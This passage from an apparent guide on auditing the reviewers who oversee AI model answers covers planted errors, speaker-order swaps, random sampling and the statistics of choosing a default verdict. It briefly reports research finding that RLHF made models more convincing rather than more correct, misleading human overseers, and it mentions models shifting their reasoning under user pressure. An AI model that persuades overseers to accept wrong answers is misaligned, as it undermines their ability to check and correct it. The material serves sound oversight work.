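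Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73% correct, but two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that working independently is better. An organisation could test this on its own overseers by asking half of them to assess a disputed step before reading the model's defence of it.

An earlier study by the same researchers tested another possible remedy. In that study, 192 people discussed questions with an older AI model, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

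Training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models on reading questions and programming problems before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The paper reports that this training did more to make the models' answers convincing than to make them correct. To compare fairly how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training, the researchers counted only the problems that the model got wrong both times.

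### Plant known errors and false objections

An auditor can measure which way an overseer leans by giving it cases whose correct verdict the auditor already knows. The cases need to include both right and wrong answers, so that the audit measures how often the overseer rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

| Planted case | What the overseer should do | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
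| Right answer, false objection | Reject the objection and accept the answer | The overseer defers to critics |
| Wrong answer, valid objection | Uphold the objection and reject the answer | The overseer defers to the model or can't follow the objection |
| Wrong answer, false objection | Reject the objection but still find the real error | The overseer checks only what the critic mentions |
| Right or wrong answer, no objection | Judge the answer by itself | This gives a baseline for measuring the critic's effect |

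The baseline also shows whether the critic is better than the overseer at recognising wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this on a small set of cases with known answers before using a critic.

Mistakes by real critics are a good source of false objections. In one of the logic puzzles, a critic claimed that a cell contained a 7 when it contained a 6, and repeated the claim after the model quoted the row. An overseer can check this claim in seconds, so one who upholds it probably isn't checking objections at all. In a programming task, a critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program failed. Finding that mistake takes more work, so it is a better test of skill.

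Some planted objections should be impossible for the overseer to settle, because those are the cases the default is for. The auditor can create them by removing the reference or calculation that would settle the objection. Suppose an overseer reviews 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones prepared in this way, and accepts 41 of the right ones and 39 of the wrong ones. This overseer can hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and in practice accepts about 80% of such answers by default, whatever the written rule is.

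### Record "cannot tell" separately from the verdict

The overseer should first rule the objection "upheld", "rejected" or "cannot tell", and then give a verdict on the answer, so that the auditor can count the undecided cases. In the example above, none of the 100 objections could be settled, so an overseer who chose "cannot tell" for only 20 of them would be badly overconfident. If the written default was to reject the answer and the overseer accepted 12 of those 20 answers, they would also be ignoring the default when they knew it applied.

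The form should record facts and leave the diagnosis until later. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), an AI grader reads conversations in which a user presses an assistant to change its position. The grader records only what the assistant committed to before and after the pressure, not whether it gave in too easily, and the researchers calculate the rates afterwards. An auditor can likewise record the overseer's view before and after it reads the objection, without labelling any single change as a mistake.

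The overseer's reasons also need checking. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of AI models that interpret images, found cases in which a model changed its reasoning to fit a user's false claim but kept its final answer. An overseer who does this may give a wrong verdict on the next similar case. But judging reasons is harder than counting verdicts. The two AI judges that labelled the responses disagreed on 23% of the single-message cases, and a third judge decided those. An auditor could likewise have two people label the overseer's reasons and a third settle their disagreements.

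### Swap the order of the speakers

To test whether the last speaker has an advantage, the auditor can have the overseer judge the same cases twice with identical wording, once with the critic's statement last and once with the model's. A human overseer may remember the first verdict, so it is better to give each version to a different, randomly chosen group of reviewers.

Suppose an AI judge reviews 100 cases twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, and gives different verdicts on 18 of them. In 14 of the 18, it sided with whoever spoke last both times. If order made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the judge probably favours the last speaker. The auditor should also repeat some cases in the same order. If that changes nearly as many verdicts, much of the difference is ordinary inconsistency.

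The same method can test other features of a case. The auditor can rewrite a blunt objection as a polite one, remove the label "critic", or add a false claim that other reviewers agree with the objection. If any of these edits changes the verdict, the overseer is responding to something other than the argument.

### Settle a random sample of unresolved cases

Planted cases show how the overseer behaves, but not how many real answers with unresolved objections are right. To find that out, the organisation has to draw a random sample of its unresolved cases and pay for whatever it takes to settle them, such as several specialists or a formal proof. The share of sampled answers that turn out to be right is a direct estimate of p, the probability used to choose a default.

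Suppose specialists settle 60 cases and find that 40 of the answers were right, or 67%. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of cases. Here it is

√(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 55% to 79%. (This approximation works poorly for very small samples or for proportions near 0% or 100%.)

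Whether that is precise enough depends on the losses from over-acceptance (A) and over-rejection (R). If they are equal, the threshold for accepting is 50%, below the whole interval, so the organisation should accept. If A is ten times R, the threshold is 91%, above the whole interval, so the organisation should reject or escalate. But if A is between about 1.2 and 3.7 times R, the threshold falls inside the interval, and the organisation can't tell from the sample which default is better.

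The organisation needs four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. With 240 cases and the same 67%, the interval would run from about 61% to 73%. At half an hour per case, specialists would spend 120 hours instead of 30. The extra 90 hours are worthwhile only if the organisation's threshold is close enough to 67% for the result to change its decision.

Specialists may also fail to settle some of the cases, in which case the result is a range. If 36 of the 60 answers prove right, 18 prove wrong and six stay unresolved, between 60% and 70% of the answers in the sample are right, before allowing for sampling error.

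The sample must also be random, since specialists who choose their own cases will probably pick the easier ones. A single figure can hide large differences between subjects. If the 60 cases are 30 proofs and 30 computer programs, the margin of error for each group is about 17 points when two thirds of the answers are right.

### When to repeat the audit

An organisation should repeat the audit whenever it replaces the model, the critic or the overseer, changes the overseer's instructions, or starts reviewing a different kind of problem, because any of these changes can affect the results considerably.

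When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, the benefit of adding a critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge was much better without a critic, which left less room for improvement. An organisation that measured the benefit with the smaller judge and then switched to the larger one would have overestimated it by a factor of about four.

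The same change to instructions can have opposite effects on different models. Elasky and colleagues also tried a shorter set of instructions without the passages about doubt, proof and checking. When there was no critic, the shorter instructions raised the score of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge by about eight points. They lowered the score of gpt-oss-20B by two to seven points, partly because that model more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

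A better model can also lower the overseer's detection rate, because the model's remaining errors may be harder to find. This happened with the checker whose detection rate fell during training. To check whether the errors or the overseer changed, the auditor can keep some old planted cases and add errors from the new model. If the overseer does as well as before on the old cases but worse on the new ones, the new errors are probably harder. The old cases must stay secret, since an AI overseer might otherwise train on them.

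The organisation can also keep sampling between audits. Suppose it settles five unresolved cases a week, or 60 every 12 weeks. If the number of right answers falls from 40 in one period to 34 in the next, the drop is ten percentage points with a margin of error of about 17, so it may be due to chance. If the number falls to 24, the drop is 27 points, and the organisation should reconsider its default. A sample of this size will miss small changes, so the organisation still needs a new audit after a major change.

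### How planted cases can mislead

The auditor's answer key may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and an AI evaluator found possible faults in 57% of them. In one task, programs had to list dates, including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine, so it failed programs that followed the instructions. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests, not to debate. When an overseer gives a well-argued ruling that contradicts the key, the auditor should check the key before counting the ruling as a mistake.

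A right answer can also come with faulty reasoning. In one mathematics problem, a model gave the correct maximum but assumed without proof which sequence would produce it, and the critic accepted this. An auditor whose answer key contained only the final number would mark the case as right. If the task was to write a proof, the auditor needs a separate label for the reasoning.

Planted errors may be too easy to catch. An auditor can quickly change a plus sign to a minus, but inventing a subtle gap in a research proof takes time and skill. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an auditor relying on the planted errors would expect 20 wrong answers to get through, when the real number is 120. Errors that real models made and reviewers found only later are more realistic, though they still leave out errors that nobody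 has found yet.

Overseers may also behave differently if they know they are being tested or if the audit contains an unusual share of wrong answers. An overseer who normally sees one wrong answer in 20 may become more suspicious when half the cases are wrong. Mixing planted cases into ordinary work avoids this but takes longer, since collecting 60 planted cases at five per 100 reviews takes 1,200 reviews. The auditor also has to remove each planted wrong answer as soon as the overseer has ruled, before it reaches anyone who might use it.
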